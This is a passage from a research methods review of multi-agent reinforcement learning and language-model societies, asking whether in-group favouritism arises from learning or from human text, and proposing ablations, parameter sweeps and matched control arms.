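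In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) supply reputations directly. Their 50 Q-learners form a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5. In each interaction, one agent, the donor, decides whether to give up some payoff so that another receives a larger benefit. The donor knows only whether the recipient belongs to its own group and whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad. A fixed norm then determines the donor's new reputation.

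| Norm | Refuse a bad agent | Refuse a good agent | Help a bad agent | Help a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) let the norm for interactions within a group differ from the norm for interactions between groups. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. When stern judging applied both within and between groups, the learners reached high levels of cooperation and fairness. When stern judging applied within groups and image scoring between them, some populations still cooperated fairly, but often only the majority benefited.

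Group size helps explain how a norm can affect the groups differently. When agents meet at random, 90% of a majority agent's interactions are with its own group, compared with 8% of a minority agent's. Majority reputations therefore depend mostly on the norm for insiders, and minority reputations on the norm for outsiders. If both groups showed equal favouritism, with every agent helping all members of its own group and nobody else, the minority would earn only 9% as much as the majority.

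The researchers found another imbalance through mathematical analysis. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority does not have the same effect on the majority. They also identified norms that could in theory support fair cooperation, but the learners did not reach it under some of these norms.

Norms that ignored group membership produced high fairness but sometimes little cooperation, so a fairness score can mislead in the same way that an equality score can after a collapse in the commons game.

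The learners discovered how to act under each norm, but the researchers supplied the norms and the groups. Human writing is full of such norms, so a language model could have learned one from its training text. Agents trained from scratch have no such norm unless they learn one or the experimenter adds it.

### When outsiders all look alike

Poor recognition can create favouritism even without a biased norm. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, simulated 1,000 agents, each playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten neighbours. The agents had one of two arbitrary group tags. Each estimated p, the chance that a partner would cooperate if it cooperated, and q, the chance that the partner would cooperate if it defected. It cooperated when

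pb − c > qb

where b is the benefit of receiving cooperation and c is the cost of giving it. With b = 3 and c = 1, p has to exceed q by more than 1/3.

Both estimates start at 1/2, so agents begin by defecting. After n mutual defections, q falls to 1/(n + 2). After the fifth, q is 1/7 and the agent tries cooperating. When agents tracked every neighbour separately, cooperation rose to about 84% both within and between groups.

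Montrey and Shultz then made agents keep one shared pair of estimates for all outsiders. Cooperation between groups rose early, because each agent now combined its experience with several outsiders, but it soon collapsed. When one outsider defected, an agent lowered its opinion of them all and started punishing neighbours that had done nothing wrong. Those neighbours then blamed the agent's whole group. Cooperation within groups survived because an agent could punish a neighbour that had defected without punishing the others.

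Favouritism shrank when cooperation was more rewarding or when there were more groups, because fewer neighbours were then blamed for one agent's defection. The researchers built the agents to be unable to tell outsiders apart, whereas the red and blue agents of Köster and colleagues developed a similar weakness through limited contact. A deep learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could first fail to tell outsiders apart and then punish them collectively.

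### Favouritism from selection across generations

Evolution can also produce favouritism without text, even if individual agents learn nothing. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) models 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helps another only if their tags differ by no more than the helper's tolerance. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which inherit both traits with occasional mutations.

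An agent loses 0.1 when it helps, and the recipient gains 1. Agents with low tolerance do well at first, because they receive help from more tolerant agents and give little in return. By chance, a few agents have similar tags and low tolerance, and they prosper by helping one another. Their descendants soon make up 75–80% of the population. Eventually a less tolerant mutant with a similar tag exploits them and founds the next dominant group. Agents helped 73.6% of the time when they had three chances per generation, but only 4.3% of the time when they had two.

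The rule itself caused part of this cooperation. Tolerance cannot fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always help each other. Ten generations after a group became dominant, on average 97% of its members had the same tag and could therefore almost never refuse one another.

Hammond and Axelrod's model of ethnocentrism adds geography by having agents interact with their neighbours. In this model, groups that favour their own members can sustain cooperation. But Bausch found in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) that even more cooperation evolved when the model had no groups. Favouritism can therefore evolve alongside cooperation without being necessary for it.

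Riolo and colleagues point out that their model can also describe a fixed population in which agents copy the tags and tolerance of more successful ones. Those agents would learn within their lifetimes, but by imitation rather than trial and error. A from-scratch control should not copy successful agents between training runs, because selection could then build up a bias that no single agent learned.

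Testing newborn agents can show whether favouritism comes from selection or learning. An evolved agent has its parents' rule for whom to favour before it meets any other agent, while an agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and should show no consistent favouritism. The experimenter can then raise the evolved newborn in a different population. If its favouritism matches its parents', selection is the likely source, but if it matches that of the agents it grew up with, the newborn probably learned it.

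## Checking for human choices built into the environment and the learner

Agents trained from scratch don't learn from parents or text, but the main objection to using them as a control is that people design the world they learn in. Researchers know that human societies have territories, markets and feuding groups, and they write games in which these can arise. They decide whether agents can attack one another, what a house is worth and who meets whom. They also choose the reward, the senses and the network, and they can keep adjusting all of these until the agents do something worth reporting. An agent that learns to guard a territory may only have found a behaviour that its designers built into the environment. Human ideas would then have shaped both this agent and the language-model agent it is compared with, the first through code and the second through text.

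The commons game shows how human choices can enter an environment. Perolat and colleagues modelled it on laboratory experiments in which people harvest a shared resource on a screen, and participants in one such experiment had often divided the resource into territories. The researchers designed the large map so that one agent could not strip it of apples but several together easily could. They wrote that to see one agent exclude the others, "we had to provide it with an advantage".

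Even if the objection is correct, a pattern found in both populations does not require human text. But the objection is a reason to doubt the wider conclusion that the pattern comes from competition and learning in general and would also appear in games that were not designed with human society in mind.

### What each study supplied

The table lists researchers' main design choices in nine of the experiments. Physical conditions, such as scarcity and walls, are ones any society might face. Social structure already contains part of the result, because it determines who belongs together, who has an advantage or who behaves badly. The last column covers the learner's network, senses and training.

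| Study and pattern | Physical conditions | Social structure | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues: unequal harvests | Apples that can run out, walls, a beam that removes rivals | None in the main test; in a separate run, only one agent has the beam | Separate networks; each agent sees itself in blue and all others in red |
| Zheng and colleagues: unequal wealth | Scattered wood and stone, water that blocks the way | Unequal building skills, starting places set by skill, a market | Shared weights; labour costs and taxes phased in during training |
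| Gabriele and colleagues: unequal capital | Luck in finding work | Capital that is more productive for some households | Shared weights |
| Jiang and Lu: unequal catches | Only three ghosts at a time | Unequal starting sizes and speeds; winners grow | A fairness reward in one group |
| Köster and colleagues: preference for own colour | Resources to collect, a beam for meeting partners | Two visible colours, a server that admits one colour at a time | An extra prediction task alongside reward |
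| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues: choice by colour | A river, boats that need two rowers | Bots whose colour predicts their behaviour | Memory in half of the agents |
| Gelpí and colleagues: stereotyped work | Wood and stone | A two-to-one skill ratio in each group, a single market | Group digits among the inputs |
| Rachum and colleagues: ranks | Costly fights | A permanent number for each agent | A learning rate chosen to resemble mice |
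| Baker: alliances | Food for two agents out of three | Random teams that share rewards during training | Noisy information about who shares rewards |

Whether a feature counts as a physical condition or as a human choice that builds in the result depends on the claim being tested. Unequal skill is ordinary in any society, but giving agents unequal skill in a study of inequality builds in part of the result. A beam is a physical condition if every agent carries one, but a designer who gives it to only one agent has chosen the winner.

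The conclusion should include whatever is listed in the "social structure" column. The red and blue agents show that learners come to prefer their own colour when they mostly meet agents of that colour, which is a weaker claim than that learners prefer their own colour whoever they meet. The objection that human choices shaped the result applies least to the main commons experiment, because all twelve agents had the same abilities and the researchers assigned no groups.

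Some design choices are easy to miss because they are omissions. In Zheng and colleagues' economy, agents can gather, trade and build, but they can't take each other's wood. The designers therefore built in secure property as well as a market, and nobody knows how unequal the same agents would become if they could steal. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents, unlike people who share a fishery, can't bargain or appeal to officials.

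How an agent sees itself can also matter. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, a red agent appears at a fixed place in its own field of view, so it sees a red figure even when it is alone. This could help its network process red partners. This effect can't be enough to produce the bias, because the bias disappeared in the layout with cells, but it could add to it. To test this, the experimenter could make every agent grey in its own view and leave its colour visible to others. If the preference for red then disappeared, it depended on how the designers drew the agent as well as on whom the agent met.

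The same agents learned from an auxiliary loss as well as from reward. This additional error score trained their networks to distinguish what the agents would actually see next from false alternatives. It contains no human text and doesn't refer to colour, but it gives a network the most practice with the images its agent sees most often, which for a red agent are mostly of red partners. Training without it would show whether reward alone produces the same behaviour.

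### Why no learner is blank

Even in a neutral world, people would still have designed the learner. Researchers argued about this in 2017, after DeepMind presented a program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and described it as starting "tabula rasa". A successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, answered that these programs were far from blank. Marcus treats what a mind can do as a function of four things:

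cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

A true blank slate would have no built-in ways of representing the world (r), no built-in knowledge (k) and almost no built-in algorithms (a), so it would learn almost entirely from experience (e). DeepMind's programs had the rules of each game, the layout of the board, a method for searching ahead through possible moves, and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. For Go, the designers also added a way of exploiting the board's symmetry, which they left out for chess, where it would not have worked.

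Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew the opposite lesson from AlphaZero, which played Go better than its predecessor and could learn other games once its designers had removed human games and everything specific to Go. Both readings fit the facts, since AlphaZero had less built in than the original AlphaGo but still had a lot.

Marcus regards DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which learned video games from the screen and the score, as closer to a blank slate. It had no built-in game rules or search method. Perolat and colleagues used that agent's learning algorithm, so by this standard the agents in the commons game have little built in.

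However, every learner needs some preference among possible rules in order to generalise, as *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives an example with 128 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. After a learner has seen 64 of the answers, 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. A learner that picks one of these rules at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

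A network's design can bias it toward simple or complicated outputs before any training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, fed them a regular grid of inputs and measured how complicated the outputs were. Virtually every network with ReLU units, a very common type of artificial neuron, produced a simple, slowly varying pattern. Some other designs tended to produce more complicated patterns. The researchers also built a network with no such bias, but its output looked like white noise and they found the network practically useless.

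One defence of the controls is that these preferences are general and have nothing to do with groups. Köster and colleagues make this case for their agents, which had a generic learning architecture and no motive to seek allies or to think well of themselves. The defence is convincing about motives, but a general preference can still affect how agents treat groups. A network that favours simple rules will learn "approach red figures" more easily than a separate rule for every individual, and it will treat a new red figure much like the old ones. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a common type of learner can form group preferences without any motive concerning groups, but it can't show that every type of learner would.

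### How researchers select environments

Researchers tend to keep and publish games in which something interesting happened. If a laboratory builds 20 games, finds favouritism in two and publishes those two, readers will see favouritism in every published game, although it appeared in only 10% of the games the laboratory built.

Selection often begins when researchers design the environment. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for language-model agents. The organisers designed its five settings, which include haggling and collective action by workers, to be "cooperation-eliciting". Researchers may also choose among existing games by their past results. One study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* looked at how much earlier models' scores had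 varied in 37 Melting Pot games, then used the three games with the least variation and the one with the most.

Large suites reduce this problem but don't remove it. In Melting Pot (2021), Leibo and colleagues aimed to cover the kinds of strategic situation that researchers commonly study, and they left out language, turn-based games and games involving physics. Much of the suite's content therefore depends on what the field had already chosen to study. Later work can narrow the range further. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that researchers start to overfit to a few favoured environments, because they expect every new method to show an improvement there.

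Learners, including standard networks, are the product of a similar selection. Teney and colleagues note that researchers have converged on the architectures that generalise well on the problems people care about.

A minor rule in the environment can determine which behaviours emerge. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Only one version ends the episode when the robot falls over. In that version, an algorithm that gets no task reward and is trained only to make its behaviours distinguishable had produced a variety of moving skills. In the other, the robot went straight into a set of frozen poses. Researchers using that second version would probably not have reported that skills emerge.

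Selecting games by their results undermines some conclusions more than others. One sound example is enough to show that human text is not necessary for a pattern, even if the researchers discarded 18 other games, provided that the result holds up in new runs. But selected games can't show that learners tend to develop the pattern, because that is a claim about frequency. Selection can also bias a comparison with language models, because picking a game where from-scratch agents are known to show favouritism makes the two populations more likely to match.

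### Six checks

The checks test whether ordinary physical conditions and learning from reward are enough to produce the pattern. They are listed in the order an experimenter should plan them.

| Check | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|
| Remove one ingredient at a time | The pattern disappears along with a piece of built-in social structure |
| Permute the colours | Agents favour the same colour whichever group wears it |
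| Sweep parameters over ranges fixed in advance | The pattern appears only near the published settings |
| Draw environments at random | Trained agents show the pattern no more often than untrained ones |
| Change the algorithm and the network | One kind of learner shows the pattern, and others that play equally well do not |
| Report all the runs | The effect over all runs is no larger than chance would produce |

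An ablation removes one ingredient from an experiment to test whether the result depends on it. Chen cites an argument by Muralidharan and colleagues that claims of emergence need ablations. Disabling the beam in the commons game was one example. An ablation should change as little else as possible. If an experimenter switched off the server that keeps red and blue agents apart, the agents would also lose half their training. It is better to keep the server and let it draw players regardless of colour. If the preference then disappeared, that would refute the claim that learners favour their own colour under any conditions, but would support the narrower claim that they do so when contact is unequal.

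Removing one ingredient at a time can miss ingredients that substitute for each other. If walls and a richer region can each produce a lasting leader, removing only one still leaves a lasting leader. Testing every combination of six ingredients takes 640 training runs (64 versions of the game with ten seeds each), compared with 70 for the full game and six single removals. Researchers can instead supplement the single removals by starting from a bare game and adding the ingredients back one by one, which takes fewer runs than testing every combination.

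**Permuting colours.** The group that is red in half the runs should be blue in the other half. If agents still choose red after the swap, the cause is the colour itself. Köster and colleagues partly covered this by testing agents of both colours. A stricter test would give every agent a new colour in each episode and make colour irrelevant to who meets whom. Familiarity could then favour neither colour, so if agents still preferred their own, that would rule out unequal contact as the explanation.

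**Sweeping parameters.** Caticha and colleagues ran a thorough sweep, although their agents receive no reward. They varied the strength of the label bias and the share of agents that had it over a grid of 300 by 300 settings, and ran two simulations of 100 agents at each. Four collective states appeared. In one, the population split into camps unrelated to the labels, while in two others trust followed the labels. The fourth came from a bias towards the other group and produced conflicting loyalties. Discrimination appeared across a broad range of settings, but it needed the bias that the researchers supplied.

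Deep learners train too slowly to test 90,000 settings, so the check should use only three to five values per parameter. The physics of the game should set the upper and lower limits for these values. Apple regrowth, for example, could range from the slowest rate at which a lone agent can sustain a harvest to the slowest rate at which twelve agents can't exhaust the stock. Perolat and colleagues varied the discount factor and the size of the network by mixing two kinds of agent and comparing their harvests. This shows which kind harvests more, but not whether the inequality between maps would persist if all the agents changed.

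**Drawing environments at random.** A random generator can place the walls and apples, or set the payoffs. In the hawk-and-dove game that produced ranks, agents benefit from giving way because hawk is the better reply to dove and dove is the better reply to hawk. If a generator drew the four payoffs independently from the same range, each condition would hold in half of games. Both would hold in a quarter, because they involve different payoffs. Ranks built on giving way therefore don't require an unusual game, though most random games would give agents no reason to form them.

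Many random worlds will be empty or impossible to play in. The experimenter can discard those where a single trained agent does no better than one acting at random, as long as the experimenter fixes this rule beforehand and it does not depend on how groups behave.

**Changing the learner.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found no algorithm that was consistently best across a handful of simulated robots. A pattern may therefore disappear under a new algorithm only because that algorithm learns the game badly, so the check in the table compares learners that play equally well. The boat-race study passes a limited version of this check, since both of its algorithms learned to choose partners by colour.

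Köster and colleagues repeated one of their settings with residual networks of three sizes in place of the original image-processing layers. Teney and colleagues found that residual connections, like ReLU units, bias a network towards simple patterns, so both designs share this bias and differ less than they seem to. A network of tanh units with large weights is biased towards more complicated patterns and would be a stricter test of the role of generalisation.

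The experimenter should also vary how the learner handles reward. Hessel and colleagues discuss clipping, a common shortcut that limits every reward to between −1 and 1. In the fruit-trading game described earlier, clipping would make a favourite fruit worth 8 points count the same as one worth 1, which would remove the reason to trade. Hessel and colleagues replaced several such hand-tuned shortcuts with components that adapt during training. The adaptive agents remained competitive on Atari games and did much better on 28 new control tasks than agents that kept the settings tuned for Atari.

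**Reporting all the runs.** Marcus recommends that machine-learning researchers register their plans in advance and publish their failures, as psychologists and medical researchers have begun to do. Researchers who train agents from scratch as a control should report the games they abandoned, the pilot runs they used for tuning and every seed, including those in which training collapsed.

These checks take a lot of computing. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rigorous performance benchmarks in reinforcement learning often require a prohibitive amount. An experimenter with limited computing can save runs by giving every seed its own random map and colour assignment. Results will then vary more between seeds, so small effects will be harder to detect, but any effect that does appear won't be specific to one map. The remaining runs should go first to ablations of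 the built-in social structure, because that is where a designer is most likely to have predetermined the result.

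## Comparing the control with a language-model population

A from-scratch control is informative only if language-model agents have done the same task. Dizaji (2024) ran both kinds of population in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Dizaji added iron to the AI Economist's world of wood, stone and houses, and let six agents trade finished houses and building skill as well as materials. Three agents were experts, and three were novices who had to buy enough skill before they could build. Dizaji then wrote a similar town for language-model agents in Concordia, a software library in which agents describe their actions in words and a "game master" determines what happens.

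Each town had three forms of government. Either each agent decided how to invest the taxes, the agents voted on it, or the planner decided alone. The from-scratch learners built most, relative to trading, when they voted. Among the language-model agents, building seemed most common under the planner when the game master's goal was equality, and under individual choice when its goal was productivity.

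The two populations' results agree only in part, and the experiment can't show why. Dizaji ran each setting once and trained the learners for only 5,000 steps, and names both as limitations. Dizaji also compared ratios for the learners but amounts for the language models, and measured equality only among the learners. The language-model agents had names such as Alice and Bob, and chose actions by asking what a person like them would do. That question encourages a model to draw on human text even when the task doesn't require it.

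### What to match

| Feature | Setting for both populations |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | The same points for the same actions |
| Information | The same observations and length of history, with no personalities or hints |
| Labels | Arbitrary names, reshuffled for each society; visible in half the societies |
| Cost of favouring | Free in half the societies of each kind, costly in the other half |
| Horizon | The same number of test rounds, with all weights frozen |
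| Population | The same number of agents and groups |
| Repetition | Many independent societies, each counted as one data point |
| Thresholds | Fixed before the first run |

Payoffs are hard to match because some language-model studies have none. In Lee's simulations, agents complimented, helped or criticised one another for 500 turns, and each action changed the trust between them, but no agent had a score to maximise. An agent trained from scratch can't learn there until the experimenter chooses what to reward. If the reward is for gaining trust, the language models' prompts must include the same goal.

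When a learner earns the same reward for helping either group, the task gives it no reason to prefer one. The experimenter should therefore train it in a version where favouritism lowers its reward, and use the equal-reward version only as a test.

The number of rounds also has to be chosen carefully, because the two populations adapt in different ways. A language model's weights stay fixed during a game, so it adapts only through the record of past rounds in its prompt. An agent trained from scratch needs long training first. Freezing its weights after training and giving both populations ten rounds with new partners makes this agent rely on memory too.

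A short test can also make a society look more rigid than it is. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) followed 100 language-model agents in a simulated town. The rank correlation between starting and final wealth was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, although the last figure comes from a single run.

Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects vary nonlinearly with group size. With one of the models Chen tested, shared history raised favouritism by 5.95 points in societies of four agents but by only 3.49 in societies of 18.

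The experimenter should set thresholds for calling an effect absent as well as for calling it present. Chen accepts that an effect is absent only if the data rule out anything larger than one point out of ten. The experimenter should also test the gap between the populations directly. Suppose language-model agents give their own group 1.2 points more than the other group and control agents give theirs 0.7 more, each with a standard error of 0.5. Only the first figure is clearly above zero, but the gap is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.7, so the two populations may not differ.

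### Arms between the extremes

A small network trained on reward differs from a commercial language model in size, design, training method and skill, as well as in whether it has learned from human text. Intermediate arms split this large difference into smaller ones.

| Arm | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|
| Small from-scratch network | Starting point |
| The language model's own network design, with random weights, trained only on reward | Size and design |
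| The same network, first trained to continue machine-made sequences | General skill at using a history |
| The same network, first trained on human text instead | Human text |
| The instruction-tuned version of that model | The developer's further training |
| The same model with a personality in its prompt | Instructions written for the experiment |

The comparison between machine-made sequences and human text is the most useful for separating the effects of inherited content from those of ability, because both networks have been trained to find patterns in long sequences but only one has been trained on text about people. The three arms with human text should be tested twice, before and after the same reward training as the other arms. The first test shows what tendencies the model already has before reward training, and the second allows a fair comparison with the text-free arms.

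A network with random weights can't read an English prompt or write a sensible reply, so the arms need a simpler interface, such as the one Johnson (2026) used in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents running small pretrained models, including GPT-2, competed for a shared resource. Each model received only a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", showing how many agents had requested the resource in each recent round. A program then used the model's probabilities for the next digit to decide whether the agent made a request.

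An untrained copy of GPT-2 could take the same test. It would probably give the eight possible digits, 0 to 7, roughly equal probability. With a capacity of two, the digits 0, 1 and 2 keep demand within capacity, so their total probability would be about 3/8. Any difference between that figure and the pretrained models' results would come from their training.

The same interface would help with base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Lee excluded them because they could not reliably produce replies in the required format. Reading the model's probabilities for a short list of actions avoids that problem.

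### When the learner lacks memory or skill

A control may show no favouritism only because it is too weak to learn it, for example because it lacks memory. In Chen's experiments, each agent had a log of about 30 past events before the main test. A network without memory would receive only the two current candidates as input. Its history effect would be zero in every run, and running more seeds would not make that result informative.

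A lack of skill has a similar effect. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes populations that chose among 16 positions with different rewards. In an earlier experiment, agents running a model with 1.5 billion parameters spread themselves almost evenly over the positions, whatever the rewards. They could not work out which positions had high rewards, but an observer might have concluded that they resisted incentives. Of the agents running the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, almost all chose the same position.

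Before the main experiment, Qian ran a cheap test of whether the larger model responded to each incentive on its own, with the pass mark set in advance. Besides checking that a from-scratch learner acquires favouritism when the task rewards it directly, the experimenter should run two similar tests:

- The learner can pick out the partner that was generous several rounds earlier when a correct choice earns points.
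- It scores about as well as the language models in a version of the task without groups.

If a learner fails any of these checks, its run provides no evidence about the influence of human text, and the experimenter should report it as inconclusive. Qian used a category for inconclusive results, "cannot answer", alongside pass and fail.

A model's weakness can also cause favouritism. In one of Chen's tests, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, while the groups otherwise favoured their own members. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, but the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. Keeping track of a group is easier than keeping track of individuals. A weak control might therefore show more favouritism than a strong language model, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that human text made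 the language model fair.

A language model can apply the idea of "my group" to any pair of names, such as Circle and Square, whereas the red and blue agents of Köster and colleagues learned about two particular colours. A learner trained on two colours has had no practice applying that idea to other labels, so failing a test with new labels wouldn't show that it lacks a tendency to favour its own group. To prepare for such a test, it needs training with new labels in each episode.

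### Three or four agents and one scarce resource

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments on the El Farol Bar problem, with three or four agents sharing a resource of capacity C. In each round, every agent either requested one unit or held back. The agents knew C and the number of agents, N, and saw how many had made requests in the last five to ten rounds.

| | At most C requests | More than C requests |
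|---|---|---|
| **Agent requests** | +1 | −1 |
| **Agent holds back** | −1 | +1 |

The researchers' main baseline is a group of agents that each request with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With N = 3 and C = 1, that probability is 1/3. All three hold back with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and exactly one requests with probability 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the overload rate. With N = 4 and C = 2, each agent requests with probability 1/2. Exactly three request with probability 4/16 and all four with probability 1/16, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

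With four agents and two units, smaller language models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can behave "dumber" than random ones, though they note that the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

But these agents had instructions to maximise their own payoffs, which the baseline doesn't do. If three agents each request half the time, the fourth wins 50% of rounds by requesting, which succeeds when at most one of the others requests. It wins only 12.5% by holding back, which succeeds only when all three others request. A selfish learner in this group would quickly start to request more often.

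Suppose all four agents request with the same probability p. They stop gaining from a change when requesting and holding back win equally often:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which gives an overload rate of 57%. Selfish agents that choose at random would therefore overload the resource slightly more often than the smaller language models did.

The payoffs also support lasting roles, and the resulting inequality requires no loyalty, hostility or difference in ability. If exactly C agents request in every round, each of them earns +1 and would earn −1 by holding back. Each of the others earns −1 and would still earn −1 by requesting, because one more request would cause an overload. No agent gains by switching, even though after 100 rounds each requester has 100 points and each of the others has −100.

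The same is true when C + 1 agents request in every round. They cause a permanent overload, so only the agents that hold back win. But if one of the requesters held back, demand would fall to C and that agent would still lose.

Occasional mistakes make this second arrangement more likely in the four-agent game. In some runs, Mori and Johnson flipped each agent's decision with probability 0.15. Suppose that, apart from these flips, two agents always request and two always hold back. One of the two holding back would win 24% of rounds by requesting and only 11% by continuing to hold back, so it should start requesting. The fourth agent should then keep holding back, because that wins 61% of rounds and requesting wins only 6%. With three agents requesting and one holding back, the resource overloads in 66% of rounds, which is between the rates for the small and large models.

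*The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* (Whitehead, 2008) derives the prediction mentioned earlier, that reinforcement learners in the El Farol problem eventually split into persistent requesters and persistent abstainers. *Learning, information, and sorting in market entry games* (2005) makes the same prediction for games in which players choose whether to enter a market. Both results concern the long run, so agents in a control that trains for only 100 rounds might not have time to split.

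A market entry game usually gives a fixed payoff for staying out, whereas holding back in Mori and Johnson's game earns +1 or −1 depending on what the other agents do. The control should therefore use those exact payoffs. Mori and Johnson list simple Q-learners among the comparisons future work should include.

### What is left for human text to explain

The "tribes" in Mori and Johnson's experiments are clusters of agents that behaved similarly, not groups whose members help one another. The researchers measured each agent's behaviour, such as how often it made requests and how long it went without the resource. They pooled 154 agents from all the runs and divided them into three clusters using k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. Two agents in the same tribe may never have played in the same game. The agents could not communicate or learn one another's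 identities, so they had no way to favour fellow members.

The largest cluster made requests in 84.5% of rounds on average, and the most cautious cluster in 20%. Through random flips alone, an agent that always tries to make a request would make one in 85% of rounds, and an agent that never tries would make one in 15%. Flips can't explain every agent's rate, since three agents made requests in every round, but they may account for much of the similarity within clusters.

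Some of the differences between clusters came from the personalities in the prompts. Of the cautious agents, 58% ended up in the cluster that rarely made requests, while 73% of the optimists and 74% of the trend-followers ended up in the one that made the most requests. When three agents all had the same personality, the overload rate ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimists.

Mori and Johnson also suggest that models overload the resource because they reason alike and act together. If agents' decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

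Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

so even a modest correlation makes extreme demand more common. In the groups with a single personality, however, the researchers' measure of diversity was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of a maximum of 3, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.14 or less. Eagerness is enough to explain most of the overload. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload a single unit in 90% of rounds, close to the rate for optimists.

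Training on human text might still influence how often a language model makes requests when its prompt gives it no personality, and how quickly its agents settle into roles. An experimenter could test this by giving the agents neutral prompts and comparing their request rates and the persistence of their roles with those of reinforcement learners in the same game.

Johnson's follow-up includes groups that influence their members, but the program creates them. A fixed rule makes agents join others with similar dispositions, build up loyalty and defect when that loyalty falls too low. Johnson notes that it is still an open question whether agents would develop such groups through interaction alone.

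### Favouritism before and after a shared history

Lee placed 20 agents in two groups called Kappa and Tilon. When the group labels were visible, agents from all six models came to trust their own group more, by between 0.014 and 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labels were hidden, the average difference was less than 0.008 in either direction. Lee attributes the bias to human text, which is full of stories about loyalty and rivalry.

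The result with hidden labels doesn't help show whether in-group favouritism comes from human text or from learning. Partners met at random and the labels were unrelated to personality or behaviour, so agents that couldn't see the labels had no way to favour their own group. Agents trained from scratch would also score about zero for favouritism under these conditions.

The result with visible labels is more informative. Agents met their own group and the other group almost equally often, so the setting lacked the unequal contact that produced a bias in Köster and colleagues' agents. If capable agents trained from scratch stayed unbiased in the same setting, content inherited from human text would become a stronger explanation for Lee's result.

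Much of the label effect disappears when agents can keep points for themselves. Chen asked agents to divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When agents could keep none, a label alone produced a median difference of about 6 points among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear effect. When they could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. Changes to one model's prompt help explain the drop. Removing a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way reduced all-or-nothing splits from over half of decisions to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points eliminated them.

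Lee's test of scarcity supports the same conclusion. Limiting each agent to two of the most valuable friendly actions in every ten turns did not significantly increase the bias in any model, and the average bias was lower in all six. However, compliments remained unlimited, so agents could still favour their group without using up their limited actions.

The table shows the points Chen's agents gave to their own group minus those they gave to the other group. In the last two columns, the agents read an invented history in which either each group favoured itself or the agents' own group favoured the other.

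| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by shared history, costly | Groups favour themselves | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

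The effect of a label alone is the most likely to be inherited, because it appears before the agents have any experience of one another. It could come from pretraining, further training by the developer or the wording of the prompt, and the intermediate arms would help to separate these causes.

Conformity to observed behaviour better explains the effect of history. Astra looked impartial in live games because it opened with an even split and then saw only even splits. It favoured its own group as soon as it read a history in which everyone else favoured theirs. Opus copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own group.

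Chen points out that an agent repeating the published findings on minimal groups would not have favoured outsiders just because the rest of its group did. This weakens the argument that the models were repeating those findings, but it does not show where they learned to conform.

An agent trained from scratch might also produce the reversal by repaying generosity. If each group favours the other, an agent receives more from outsiders and has a reason to give more back to them. The experimenter could separate reciprocity from conformity by varying what an agent receives independently of what it sees others do.

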